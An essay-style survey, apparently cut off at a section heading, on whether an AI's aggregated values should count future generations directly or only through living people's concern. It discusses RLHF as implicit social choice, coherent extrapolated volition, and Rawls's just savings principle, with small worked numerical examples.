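# Future Generations in AI Value Aggregation: Direct Standing or Protection Through Living People's Concern

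## What it means for a future being to count in an AI's values

Value aggregation means combining the values or interests of many individuals into one standard that guides an AI. It is needed whenever an AI's behaviour affects many people who disagree. Future beings cannot take part in this process. They are the people, animals and possible digital minds (minds running on a computer, with experiences or interests) who do not yet exist when developers set the AI's values. Some proposals for very advanced AI would combine only the values of the people alive at the time, so future beings would matter to the AI only as far as living people care about them. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether that would protect future beings or whether their interests need to be counted directly.

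Developers of language models already aggregate values, mostly without describing it that way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for steering a chatbot after its initial training, human annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a second model to score responses by predicting those picks, then adjust the chatbot towards responses that score well. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this method treats disagreement between annotators as noise around a shared truth. When annotators really do disagree, giving each response a single score resolves their differences by a voting rule that nobody chose. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, that rule is the Borda count, which scores a response by the probability that a randomly drawn annotator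 prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative.

People outside the pool of annotators affect that probability only through annotators who happen to have them in mind. People who do not exist yet are always outside the pool.

### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to turn conflicting individual preferences into a collective decision. Baum (2020) applies it to AI in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* and separates three choices that designers have to make: whose values to include (standing), how to find out what those values are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation).

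Baum's running example is a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from its occupants. That design gives standing only to the occupants, and not to anyone else who lives with the pollution. Baum cites a finding that the way engineers program such cars can change energy use per mile by 13 percent, which becomes a large difference across a worldwide fleet.

Measurement can change the result just as much. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people trade present gains and losses against future ones. The annual discount rates ranged from minus 6 percent, where the future counts for more than the present, to infinity, where it counts for nothing. Over 200 years, even a 1 percent annual rate reduces a benefit to about 14 percent of its value, and a 3 percent rate reduces it to about 0.3 percent.

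Aggregation is difficult even when everyone agrees on who is in the group and what each member wants. Suppose one person ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so majority voting yields no winner. Designers can use other rules, such as seeking consensus or favouring whoever does worst, but *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these rules carry different moral priorities. Future people may also vastly outnumber the living, so "one individual, one vote" could give them control of the whole decision.

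Baum insists that designers must decide who counts at the start and cannot leave that decision to the AI, because any procedure for deciding who counts begins with some people already counting. For example, women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) says that a small number of people now make most of these choices, and calls for opening them up to "all affected actors". Taken literally, that phrase includes people who are not born yet, but the procedures the researchers have in mind involve deliberation and representation among the living.

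### Coherent extrapolated volition

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is the best-known proposal for acting on the values of everyone alive. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) as a goal for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. The AI would do what existing humans would agree on wanting if they knew more and reflected for longer.

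Yudkowsky explains "volition" with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and guesses that it is in box A, when it is actually in box B. Fred asks for box A, but his volition is for box B, because he would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolating someone's volition means working out what they would want under better conditions. Yudkowsky later listed the main ones in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*: knowing more facts, considering more arguments, and having more self-knowledge and self-control.

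"Coherent" refers to agreement between the extrapolated wishes of different people. The AI would act on a wish that nearly everyone might share, such as not being killed by a runaway machine, but would leave alone a matter people might never agree on, such as pizza toppings. The strength and clarity of wishes also count, so a strong, settled wish held by 10 percent of humanity might offset a weak, confused one held by 60 percent.

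The extrapolation base is the set of individuals whose values the AI idealizes and combines. In 2004 Yudkowsky described it as the billions of people "now in existence", and the later account keeps to that. The base includes young children and tribes who have never heard of AI, but not the dead, animals or people who are not yet born. Yudkowsky defends this boundary, and critics attack it. He suggests that the extrapolated majority might later move it, for instance by deciding to extend citizenship to chimpanzees in a further round. Future people could be included in the same way, but living people would make that decision, as men did when women sought the vote.

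In Baum's terms, CEV gives standing to living humans, measures their values by idealizing them, and aggregates those values by looking for agreement. Idealization corrects what people in the base want, but it does not add anyone to the base. *Position* (2026), which proposes fixed limits on what extrapolated wishes can override, makes the related observation that under CEV the test of correctness is still what humanity would want.

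Under CEV, how much future beings count therefore depends on idealized concern, the concern a person would have for others after full information and long reflection. This could be much greater than the concern people feel now. Someone who has never thought about people living two centuries from now might care a good deal about them after learning how present choices will affect them. Reflection can also lead someone to oppose creating future people. Baum's example is the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded after careful argument that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. His reasons included concern for the people who would otherwise come into existence, so more concern for future people does not always mean more provision for them.

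### Direct and indirect standing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines a being as having moral status if it matters morally to some degree for its own sake. Under the older "indirect theories" covered in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics*, animals lack this status and may deserve concern only because of some relation they have to human beings.

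A similar distinction applies to AI design. A being has direct standing if the aggregation includes its values or interests regardless of whether anyone else cares about it. It has indirect standing if it counts only because beings with direct standing care about it. Under CEV, as Moret describes it in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, excluded beings would have only indirect standing, because the AI would weigh their interests only to the extent that idealized humans cared about them.

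A being's standing in an AI's values can differ from its moral status. A designer may be convinced that future people matter fully for their own sake and still give them only indirect standing, because the designer expects living people to reach the same conclusion after thinking about it.

A small case shows what each kind of standing puts on the scale. Suppose an AI controls a deposit of a scarce mineral. It can use the mineral up now, which is worth 10 units of well-being to living people. Or it can leave the mineral for people born in 200 years, to whom it would be worth 50. (The numbers are invented.)

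Under indirect standing, the AI counts the 50 units only at the value living people place on them. If living people care half as much about a unit of well-being for those later people as about a unit of their own, the AI weighs 25 against 10 and leaves the mineral in the ground. If they care a tenth as much, it weighs 5 against 10 and uses the mineral up. The break-even point is one fifth. If living people stopped caring altogether, the AI would give the 50 units no weight, although the people living 200 years from now would have just as much to lose.

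Under direct standing, the AI counts the 50 units, multiplied by whatever weight the designers chose. At full weight the AI leaves the mineral, even if living people change their minds about future generations. At a weight of one tenth, the AI uses it up if living people's concern adds nothing. Direct standing therefore protects future generations only if the weight is large enough.

Both can operate together, because living people do not stop caring about their descendants when an AI starts counting those descendants directly. Write *w* for the direct weight and *c* for living people's concern, each measured against the weight of a living person's own well-being. The AI saves the mineral when

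(*w* + *c*) × 50 > 10.

When *w* is zero, later people have only indirect standing. CEV would use the wishes that people share instead of adding up units, but it would also depend on concern in the base. If no one in the base cared about later people, CEV would give no reason to leave them the mineral.

Indirect standing may protect some groups well. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, but Baum thinks that leaving children out of an AI's aggregation might do little harm as long as their parents are included, because parents invest so heavily in their children. He is more worried about future generations, since people tend to value them less than the present one. The philosopher Iason Gabriel shares this worry in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He writes that an AI aligned with living people's preferences or interests can show concern for future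 people if the living care about them or have a stake in their welfare, but that this concern probably weakens as those people grow more distant. He would rather base concern for their welfare on the idea that they have value themselves.

### Welfare and views

Direct standing can attach to a being's welfare (how well its life goes) or to its views (what it thinks ought to happen). Baum defines standing in terms of views, as having one's ethics included in the process, while Moret widens the definition to include interests. Gabriel similarly distinguishes an AI that does what is best for a person from one that follows that person's preferences, and notes that people sometimes prefer what harms them.

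The 50 units in the mineral case are units of welfare. To estimate them, a planner has to forecast whether people in 200 years will still need the mineral or will have found a substitute, and how much worse they would live without it. The planner can forecast these circumstances without anyone speaking on those people's behalf. But those people might also hold views about the mineral, such as that their ancestors should have used it to cure a disease, or that digging it up at all was vandalism. Baum observes that no survey, brain scan or record of behaviour can reach people who do not exist. An AI that counts their views therefore has to predict what they will think or rely on a proxy, meaning a living person, office or model that speaks for them.

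Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Some would be horrified that federal law forbids slavery in every state, and even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage. Someone appointed in 1800 to speak for the people of 2000 would probably have got their opinions badly wrong, but would have been right to assume that they would need food and clean water.

Moral theories differ over whether they need future people's views or their welfare. De-Shalit (1998), in *Future generations, obligations to*, summarizes utilitarianism as counting the interests of future people equally with those of present people. Contract theories base morality on the agreement of everyone affected, so they face the problem of whose views to consult when some of those people do not exist. For an AI, the difference may be small in practice. Baum expects that a car that counted future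 people's views and a car that counted their welfare could both drive to save fuel. He thinks it matters more whether the AI counts those people at all.

### How much concern there is, and whether concern is enough

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* sets out why people living 200 years from now have nothing to bargain with: generations that never overlap cannot trade favours, and the living hold a permanent advantage in power over remote generations. Direct standing in an AI's values would not remove that advantage, since living designers would have to grant that standing. But it would make future people's protection depend on a decision designers make once, rather than on the continuing concern of living people.

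How much this matters depends partly on how much living people care, which *c* represents in the mineral case. Evidence comes from surveys, from laboratory experiments in which participants can make sacrifices for a later group, and from the record of governments and AI developers, which shows what people do when caring requires them to give something up. None of this measures idealized concern, which nobody can observe, so it is evidence about CEV only to the extent that reflection would leave people's priorities roughly unchanged.

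Whether any amount of caring would be enough is a separate question that better surveys would not answer. If *c* were 1, living people would care about people 200 years from now as much as about themselves, and the AI would save the mineral. That would satisfy someone who judges designs purely by this outcome, but someone who thinks the later people have a claim to the mineral could still object that they are getting it as a gift. Contract theorists address this disagreement, notably in the dispute over whether John Rawls could base duties to later generations on concern for descendants. It also arises in the arguments over CEV's base. Economists take a level of concern as given and work out what happens with and without direct weight. Practical designs for including future beings directly also matter, because the case against relying on living people's concern is much weaker if every alternative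 fails worse.

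## Rawls's savings principle and whether it can rest on concern for descendants

The American philosopher John Rawls held that principles of justice are the ones people would agree to under fair conditions. He imagined them agreeing in an "original position", where the parties are rational, want the best for themselves and take no interest in how the others do. A "veil of ignorance" hides from each party their class, talents, tastes and place in society, so nobody can tailor a principle to suit themselves. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) points out that no such meeting has to happen. Anyone can work out what the parties would choose by reasoning under the same limits.

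Rawls thought the parties would choose equal basic liberties, fair equality of opportunity and the "difference principle", which allows inequalities of income and wealth only if they benefit the least advantaged. He also needed a rule for what each generation leaves to later ones, which he called the just savings principle. It sets how much of its output a society should invest rather than consume, whether in factories and machines or in health and education.

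Rawls never put figures on the savings principle, but *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth* (Picchio, 2024) describes how the required saving changes as a society grows richer. A poor society saves a little and a richer one saves more, until just institutions are secure. After that, net saving can fall to zero, and each generation only has to maintain what it inherited. Later generations have no claim to be richer than earlier ones. The savings principle also limits the difference principle, so a society may not raise the living standards of its poorest members by using up what later generations will need to keep their institutions just.

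This is a modest demand by the standards of utilitarian economics, which Rawls was partly reacting against. In *The good news about just saving*, a 2020 talk, Mogensen cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's model, in which the best policy for all generations together has the present one save at least two thirds of its output. Rawls wanted to avoid such heavy demands, but he had trouble showing why his parties would agree to save anything at all.

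### Why the parties save nothing

Rawls assumed that everyone in the original position belongs to the same generation, although they do not know which one. He called this the "present time of entry" interpretation. To see what follows from it, suppose that a generation which inherits no savings and makes none lives at a level of 2. Saving for its successors costs it 1, and savings left by its ancestors would add 2. (The numbers are invented, but they fit a table of Picchio's that comes up later.)

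| | Ancestors saved | Ancestors did not save |
|---|---|---|
| This generation saves | 3 | 1 |
| This generation does not save | 4 | 2 |

A generation does better if it does not save, whether or not its ancestors saved. The parties do not know whether their ancestors saved, but they know that their own choice cannot change this. As Rawls wrote in a passage quoted in Hubin's *Justice and Future Generations* (1976), "there is nothing the parties can do to affect it". So the parties agree that nobody has to save for posterity.

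The veil of ignorance normally prevents this kind of selfishness. A party who might turn out to be poor will not agree to a rule that favours the rich. But the parties all belong to the same generation, so they can favour it without knowing which one it is, by agreeing that nobody has to save.

The difference principle does not justify saving for later generations either. It lets the better off gain only if the worse off gain as well, and later generations cannot compensate earlier ones. The first generation to save is probably the poorest, so saving makes the worst-off people in history even worse off.

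### Why not invite every generation?

The obvious remedy is to put people from all generations into the original position. A party who might live after centuries of saving or waste has a selfish reason to want earlier generations to save. Rawls rejected such an assembly because he thought it would "stretch fantasy too far".

Hubin finds this arbitrary, since an assembly of everyone now alive is a fantasy too. He adds that Rawls did not need to include the other generations and could instead have hidden from the parties that they are contemporaries. Brandstedt (2016), in *The Savings Problem in the Original Position*, is more sympathetic to Rawls, because the original position is meant to help people organize their own thinking, and it is hard to imagine yourself negotiating over principles that would settle whether you exist.

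An assembly of everyone who will ever live is hard to imagine, and asking it to choose a savings principle is also circular. Savings policy affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after enough generations two different policies would produce entirely different populations. Who will ever live therefore depends on which principle the assembly picks, but its membership must be settled before it can pick one. Gustafsson and Mogensen (2025) argue in *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance* that an assembly makes no sense if some of its possible decisions would mean that some of its members had never existed.

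One possible solution is to include everyone who might exist in the original position, but this would give people who will never live a say over principles that will never govern them. They would also have to judge whether existing is better for them than never existing, and many philosophers doubt that this comparison is meaningful. David Heyd's *A Value or an Obligation?* concludes that because Rawls does not directly address the identity of possible people, his theory cannot fully settle the conditions for including future people.

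Hubin noticed a related circularity. Rawls thinks questions of justice arise only where goods are moderately scarce. If resources run out altogether, people cannot cooperate on fair terms. Whether a later generation lives in moderate scarcity depends partly on how much earlier generations save. So if an assembly included only generations for whom justice is possible, its decision about how much to save would help determine which generations belong to it.

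### The family-line repair

In 1971 Rawls kept the parties in one generation but changed what they want. His motivational assumption is that they represent family lines, with "ties of sentiment" between one generation and the next. Parties who care about their children will not agree to leave them nothing.

In a passage that Partridge quotes in *Rawls and Posterity* (1977), Rawls says the parties' goodwill covers at least two generations. Each party cares about someone in the next generation, and everyone in the next generation has someone in this one who cares about them. The second generation will care about the third, the third about the fourth, and so on, so Rawls thought these overlapping concerns would protect everyone without anyone having to care about the whole future.

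The idea that the savings principle can rest on concern for descendants is attractive, and close to the reason many people would give for wanting to leave the world in good shape. It also handles a case that causes trouble for later versions of Rawls's theory. The first generation to save gets nothing from its ancestors, but as Picchio notes, it would still have a reason to save if it cared about its children.

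Jane English, a former student of Rawls, objected in 1977 that the duty to save was, in words that Picchio quotes, "in effect, being built into the premises of the theory". The parties were supposed to have no interest in one another, but Rawls gave them one in the single case where the theory would otherwise have produced an embarrassing answer. Partridge finds this conflict within three consecutive paragraphs of the book, where Rawls requires each party to care about someone in the next generation and also writes that a conception of justice should not presuppose extensive ties of natural sentiment.

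Rawls might not have minded this much. He was open about adjusting the original position, and Gustafsson and Mogensen cite his remark that "We want to define the original position so that we get the desired solution." But his method also requires the conditions he builds in to be ones that people widely think reasonable to impose on an argument about justice. Ignorance of your own class meets this requirement easily, because most people agree that a rule should not favour whoever wrote it. Affection for your own children is harder to defend as a condition of fairness. Brandstedt says that a society that neglected its descendants would strike us as careless and hard to understand, but that it is not obvious why a lack of affection should make it unfair.

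English also pointed out that the assumption does not say how much the parties care. Parents might be willing to go hungry to send a child to college, or only to buy a cheaper car. Without knowing how much the parties care, nobody can say what savings rate they would choose. In the mineral case, the result depended on whether living people's concern was above or below one fifth, and Rawls's assumption does not specify a level.

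Concern for descendants does not cover everyone. Some adults have no children, and some children have parents who do not care about them. Partridge observes that people sometimes choose not to have children because they worry about overpopulation, so being a parent is a poor test of concern for the future. Parental concern can also be too narrow. He imagines a landowner who preserves Yellowstone as a private estate for his own descendants, closed to everyone else. The landowner would be saving generously for his family, but this would hardly be justice between generations.

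### How far affection reaches

Hubin asked why the parties' concern should stop after one or two generations, and why it should cover families but not other groups. If it does stop that soon, the parties have no reason to save for later generations, and they would choose a rule that provides only for their children and perhaps their grandchildren.

The natural reply is that people who care about their children will also care about what their children care about, which includes the grandchildren, and so on through later generations. Hubin thinks this reply has considerable merit but that Rawls cannot use it, because it relies on the interests the children will have in real life, once they are parents themselves. If the parties can promote their children's real-life interests, they can surely promote their own, and many of them will have children they love. Self-interested parties would then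 choose to save anyway, and Rawls would not have needed his extra assumption.

Hubin instead leaves the parties selfish and lets them know the psychological fact that people who have children usually treat their children's well-being as part of their own. He accepts that, on this view, if people had no concern even for the next generation, there would be no duty of justice with regard to it. He also thinks such duties concern future people but are not owed to them, because he cannot see how someone who is not yet a person could hold a claim. The abstract of *Justice and future generations* goes further and says it is misconceived to try to base duties between non-overlapping generations on a contract.

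Hubin shows that Rawls is inconsistent, but leaves open whether a chain of affection could in fact protect distant people. That depends on what they need protecting from. Capital passes down a chain quite well. Parents who want their children to be comfortable leave them farms, machines and schools, and the grandchildren benefit from whatever survives, without anyone having to think about people 200 years away.

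Natural resources are different, as Hubin points out, because they do not accumulate. Each generation could leave plenty for the next one or two while the total ran down. Some policies also cause harms that skip the near generations altogether. Picchio, citing the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, calls these policies "time bombs". Suppose a society can bury toxic waste in a cheap container that will leak after 150 years or an expensive one that will last 10,000. With the cheap container, the children and grandchildren of the people who bury it would be safe and slightly richer. Each of the next few generations could love its own children and still have no reason to dig up the waste.

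If each generation cared about the next as strongly as about itself, a long enough chain of concern might still stop people from burying the waste. Any weaker concern shrinks with each generation, and economic models of fading altruism quantify how fast. Rawls's assumption offers even less protection, because it guarantees the parties' goodwill for only about two generations. It therefore gives them no reason to leave the mineral deposit alone for beneficiaries who will live 200 years from now.

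Brandstedt adds that most real people care greatly about their children, yet climate change is happening anyway. This suggests, but does not show, that their affection is too short-sighted, since many people who do worry about the distant future may find that they can achieve little alone.

### Wider kinds of concern

Some of Rawls's critics kept the idea that living people's motives could ground the duty, but looked for motives broader than parental concern. Partridge proposes a need for "self-transcendence", a need to be part of something that will outlast you, such as a place, a cause or an institution. He thinks this need comes from how people develop a sense of self among others, and that those who lack it become alienated and lose self-respect. Rawls already counts self-respect as something everyone wants, whatever else they want. The parties would therefore know that in real life they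 will probably care about something that will outlast them, even though they do not know what.

Brandstedt makes a similar argument using what he calls "sustainability of values". He draws on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who guessed that many activities would lose their point if people knew that humanity would end soon after their own deaths. Cancer research and large building projects are clear examples, but the point of taking part in a tradition may also depend on someone carrying it on. On this view, living people have a stake in humanity's survival whether or not they have children. Brandstedt allows that someone who cares only about present pleasure would have no such stake, but a person behind the veil cannot know that they are like that.

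This widens the group of people with a reason to save, and it avoids the objections about childless adults and neglectful parents. But it still protects future people for the sake of something the living value. A cathedral builder has reason to want successors who will finish the cathedral. If the people of 2226 have no interest in cathedrals, or in anything else we have started, it is less clear what he has reason to do for them.

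Other writers base obligations to future people on cooperation instead of affection. Generations overlap, so people deal with both the young and the old, and a pension system can run indefinitely because today's workers expect tomorrow's workers to support them. Brandstedt discusses this example from the philosopher Joseph Heath and finds it convincing for schemes that already exist. But like family affection, this kind of cooperation doesn't cover distant harms, since nobody in the pension scheme loses anything if the waste leaks in 150 years.

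Brian Barry, another early critic, described Rawls's treatment of future people as an extension of the way a theory of justice for equals treats children (1989, quoted in Forster's *Rawlsian Justice*, 2019). Children cannot bargain, so their claims depend on adults, and future people are in an even weaker position because they will never be able to return a favour or retaliate. By 1995 Barry had concluded that reciprocity could not ground any duties to them.

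Forster responds by relying on what Rawls called natural duties, such as the duty not to injure others and the duty to help them when the cost is small. Rawls says that people owe these to persons generally, without any agreement or exchange of benefits, so they might cover the unborn. But he also says that the natural duties are the ones the parties would acknowledge in the original position. If the parties are selfish contemporaries, they have the same reason to leave distant generations out of these duties as they had to refuse to save.

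### A rule you would want your ancestors to have followed

Rawls came to agree that the motivational assumption was defective. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) and *Justice as Fairness* (2001), he made the parties selfish again and required them to choose a savings principle that they would want all previous generations to have followed. He credited the idea to the philosophers Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit, and acknowledged that English had reached it independently.

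The condition excludes the rule "nobody has to save", because no party wants its ancestors to have followed it. It also does not mention love. Pontin, in *The Role of 'Previous Generations' in the Just Savings Principle*, thinks the condition is also an improvement because previous generations really existed, which makes them easier to think about than people who do not exist yet. This argument has some merit, since a person can look at a sewer system or a public library and understand that somebody paid for it.

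But it is unclear what "want" means in this condition, as Mogensen points out. If the parties choose the rule that they would most like their ancestors to have followed, they will ask for ancestors who saved nearly everything, and then they will have to do the same. That would bring back the harsh savings rates that Rawls was trying to avoid. Perhaps the condition only removes unacceptable rules from the list, and the parties then choose selfishly from the rest. That reading requires an explanation of which rules are acceptable, and of why no similar filter applies when the parties choose principles for people living at the same time. Brandstedt also suspects that the condition is ad hoc. Rawls's other conditions are general, such as the requirement that a principle not mention anyone by name, but this one seems to be there only to solve the savings problem.

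The parties may want their ancestors to have saved, but the first generation to save has no ancestors who did, so it gives up resources and gets nothing back. If the parties knew that they were in this generation, they would refuse to save. They do not know which generation they are in, so they cannot rule out being in the first.

The philosopher Daniel Attas has replied that a "first generation" belongs to mythology, since human societies emerged gradually. Picchio, however, means the first generation in a system of fair cooperation to give up some of its own consumption for later ones, not the first humans. Gustafsson and Mogensen add that a blurry boundary does not show that there was nothing on the other side of it. Simply assuming that the parties live later on does not solve the problem either, because that would be as convenient an addition to the theory as the ties of sentiment were.

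### Picchio's table

Picchio tries to show that selfish parties would accept the risk. His table gives the income and wealth each generation would have with and without Rawls's principle.

| | First generation | Second | Third | Every later generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No saving | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rawls's savings principle | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The first generation loses 1. The second also saves but inherits enough to come out ahead at 3. From the third onwards, everyone lives at 5, the level at which just institutions are secure and net saving can stop.

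The parties' choice depends on how they deal with uncertainty. Under maximin, a person picks the option whose worst outcome is best. The worst outcome is 2 without saving and 1 with it, so parties who use maximin refuse to save, however much later generations would gain.

Rawls thought maximin made sense only when a person cannot estimate probabilities, has little to gain beyond the guaranteed minimum, and faces some possible outcome that they could hardly accept. Picchio argues that the savings choice meets only the first condition. The parties cannot estimate their chance of being in the first generation, since they do not know how many generations there will be. But they have a great deal to gain, and living at 1 instead of 2 is tolerable because Rawls's principle asks little of poor societies.

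Picchio therefore recommends maximax, the rule of choosing the option whose best possible outcome is highest. The best possible outcome is 5 with saving and 2 without it, so the parties save. He limits the rule to cases where probabilities are unavailable, the possible gain is large and no outcome is unacceptable.

Picchio then adds a principle that requires some growth forever. Under this principle, the first four entries in the table are 1, 3, 4 and something above 5. The third generation does slightly worse than under Rawls's principle because it has to keep saving, but the best outcome is higher. Parties who use maximax therefore choose endless growth. This departs from Rawls, who explicitly said that justice does not require endless growth and thought that beyond some point great wealth was more likely to be a hindrance.

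A referee raised a worse problem, which Picchio discusses at length. A principle could keep every generation but the last at 1 so that the last could live in extraordinary luxury. Maximax picks this principle because its best outcome is better than any other principle's, and Picchio has already said that living at 1 is tolerable. He replies that the parties cannot consider being the last generation. They think of society as cooperation that continues from one generation to the next, and nobody inside it can know where it will end, although they can know where it began.

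I doubt that this is enough, and

 a small change to the example shows why. Let every generation live at 1 until the hundredth, which spends the accumulated wealth, and then let the cycle start again. A party can imagine being in the hundredth generation without imagining that society ends there. Maximax picks this principle too. Picchio has a separate objection that would exclude it, which is that a privileged generation takes a free ride on the others. But then fairness between generations is doing the work, and maximax is not.

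The parties can reach the sensible answer with a less extreme rule. By saving, a party loses 1 if it is in the first generation, gains 1 if it is in the second, and gains 3 if it is in any later one. Saving therefore does better on average whenever a party thinks its chance of being in the first generation is below one half. This requires a rough judgement of probability, which Picchio says the parties cannot make, but relying on that judgement seems safer than using a rule that ignores everything except the best outcome.

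### Saving as good news about the past

The table compares a history in which everyone saves with one in which nobody does. Rawls originally argued that the parties cannot choose between histories, because the past is fixed. Mogensen offers an explanation of how they can reason as if they were choosing one.

He draws on a dispute about rational choice. Causal decision theory tells people to do whatever they expect to cause the best results. Evidential decision theory tells them to do whatever they would be most pleased to learn they were going to do. The two theories give different advice in Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor has put either a million dollars or nothing in a closed box, next to an open box containing 1,000 dollars. You may take the closed box alone or take both, and the predictor put the million in only if she predicted that you would take the closed box alone. Causal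 theorists take both, because their choice cannot change what is in the closed box and taking both gets them an extra 1,000 dollars. Evidential theorists take only the closed box, because doing so is strong evidence that it contains the million.

Mogensen argues that the parties face a similar situation. He extends Rawls's assumption that everyone complies with the principles of justice to earlier generations. If the parties choose a principle that requires saving, they learn that their ancestors saved, and if they choose one that does not, they learn that their ancestors left them nothing. English had made a similar point in 1977, and Hubin had asked why Rawls did not assume that the parties' predecessors complied.

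The earlier two-by-two table shows the difference. Let *q* be the probability that the ancestors saved. A causal reasoner uses the same *q* for both options:

- saving gives 3*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q*
- not saving gives 4*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + 2*q*

Not saving wins by 1 whatever *q* is. An evidential reasoner lets *q* depend on the choice. If the parties choose not to save, *q* is zero and they expect 2. If they choose to save, their ancestors saved too, unless they are the first generation and have no ancestors who could have done so. So *q* is the probability that they are not first, and saving is better when

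1 + 2*q* > 2,

which means when *q* is more than one half. The first-generation problem is still there, but it has become an ordinary risk. A party who used maximin would still refuse, since the worst case with saving is still 1. Mogensen accepts that the savings rate depends on which rule for handling uncertainty the parties follow.

One objection is that this is just another addition made to get the right answer. Mogensen replies that Rawls's theory needed evidential reasoning all along. Rawlsians assume that the parties will agree, because they are all in the same position and will reason alike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two parties both prefer principle P, worth 6 to each, to principle Q, worth 5, and get nothing if they disagree. An evidential reasoner treats their own choice of P as proof that the other will choose P, and picks it. A causal reasoner who initially thinks the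 other has a 30 percent chance of choosing P expects 1.8 from P and 3.5 from Q, and picks Q. Mogensen does not claim that causal theorists cannot solve this problem, only that Rawlsians have ignored the possibility of disagreement without justification.

Brandstedt disagrees about compliance. He says Rawls assumed it from the start and still had a savings problem, because fairness in the original position concerns only relations between contemporaries. On that reading, what earlier generations did is irrelevant. This reading is coherent, but it makes Rawls's later condition hard to understand, because under that condition the parties must consider what earlier generations did.

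### When saving changes who is born

The evidential reading also solves a problem for Rawls's later condition, which is that savings rates affect who comes into existence. Almost nobody alive today would exist if their ancestors had saved at a different rate. People who are glad to be alive might therefore want their ancestors to have saved at exactly the rate they did, even if it was greedy or foolish. It would be absurd to conclude that the rate was therefore just. Mogensen's parties avoid this conclusion because they already know that they exist. No choice of principle can be good or bad news about their existence, so it doesn't affect which principle they choose.

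Gustafsson and Mogensen describe a harder case. The first generation can either save for a second generation that will live much better, or consume everything and have no descendants. Suppose the parties think their choice causes one of these histories. Each can then reason that the second generation's existence depends on the choice, while their own does not, because they are already here choosing. They conclude that they must be the first generation, so they consume everything.

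The reasoning fails if the parties' choice is only evidence of whether a second generation exists and has no effect on whether it does. If they choose to consume everything, they learn that they are the first and only generation, whereas if they choose to save, they learn that there is a second generation and that they may well belong to it, which is better news.

This also makes the assembly of all generations possible again. Its members do not decide who will exist, so they cannot vote anyone, including themselves, out of existence. Gustafsson and Mogensen conclude that the parties can be all the people who ever actually live, past, present and future, and need not include merely possible people.

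Whether such parties would choose to save depends on how they assign probabilities to their possible positions. In one of the paper's examples, not saving gives an average level of 5. If the first generation saves, it lives at 1, and there is an even chance that a second generation will follow and live at 13. Saving has an expected level of 7 for a party who thinks it equally likely to be in either generation. The expected level is 5 for a party who treats three positions as equally likely: first with a successor, second, and first without a successor. It is 4 for a party who first divides the probability evenly between there being a second generation and there not being one, and then evenly among the generations that exist in each case. Gustafsson and Mogensen favour the last method, because the other two can lead to a sequence of choices that leaves everyone worse off however chance turns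 out.

The resulting principle tells a society to maximize the expected average well-being of everyone who ever lives. This treats generations impartially but offers little to people whose existence is in question. If a generation has a well-being of 5 and could have an equally large generation of successors with a well-being of 4, having them would lower the average to 4.5. The principle would therefore favour having no descendants, even if they would have been glad to live. Gustafsson and Mogensen acknowledge that the standard objections to average utilitarianism may count against this whole kind of contract theory.

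### Concern, a seat, or ignorance

Because Rawls's parties represent family lines, later generations have only indirect standing and count only as far as the parties care about them. Partridge's idea of self-transcendence and Brandstedt's idea of the sustainability of values extend that concern, but later generations still depend on it for their standing. In the mineral case, both ideas increase living people's concern for future people but still give future people's interests no direct weight.

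An assembly of all generations gives future people direct standing because they speak for themselves in it. It is the only one of the arrangements in which someone could say that the people of 2226 have agreed to anything. Its drawback is the puzzle about who belongs in the assembly, which Gustafsson and Mogensen solve only by adopting a contested theory of rational choice.

Ignorance of one's own generation is another way that can give future people weight, without requiring them to take part or anyone to care about them. A living person reasons without knowing when they live, and counts the 50 units in the mineral case because those units might be their own. The weight does not fade with distance in time. But ignorance alone does not produce this result. In Rawls's first argument, the parties did not know which generation they were in, and they still saved nothing. They also have to see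 their choice as covering their ancestors, whether through Rawls's later condition, Hubin's suggestion of hiding the fact that they are contemporaries, or Mogensen's evidential reasoning.

None of this gives real people a motive to comply. Someone outside the original position knows roughly when they live and what their ancestors left them, and they learn nothing new about either by saving. Partridge thought the parties would agree to a savings principle only if they expected actual people to keep to it, and that actual people would need some real concern for the future to do so. Concern for descendants may therefore be necessary for people to carry out the duty to save, even if it is a poor basis for that duty.

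Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition gives people more knowledge before asking what they want, while Rawls's veil takes knowledge away. A fully informed person knows that they will not be alive in 200 years, so if they decide to leave the mineral in the ground, it will be because they care about the people who will be alive then.

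## Arguments for and against counting future beings only through living people's idealized values

One of Yudkowsky's aims for CEV was to stop the builders of a superintelligence from ruining the future for those who come later. He asks what the ancient Greeks should have done if they had built one. If they had given it their own values, it would have gone on promoting glorious deaths in battle. Under CEV, it would have followed their idealized values. Their descendants had the most to gain from this, but CEV would have extrapolated only the values of the Greeks alive at the time.

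Yudkowsky argues for limiting the base to living humans in reply to people who would add mammals, intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe, or the dead. He does not discuss people not yet born, so applying his reasons to them extends his argument, and some of the reasons fit them much better than others do.

### Letting reflection decide

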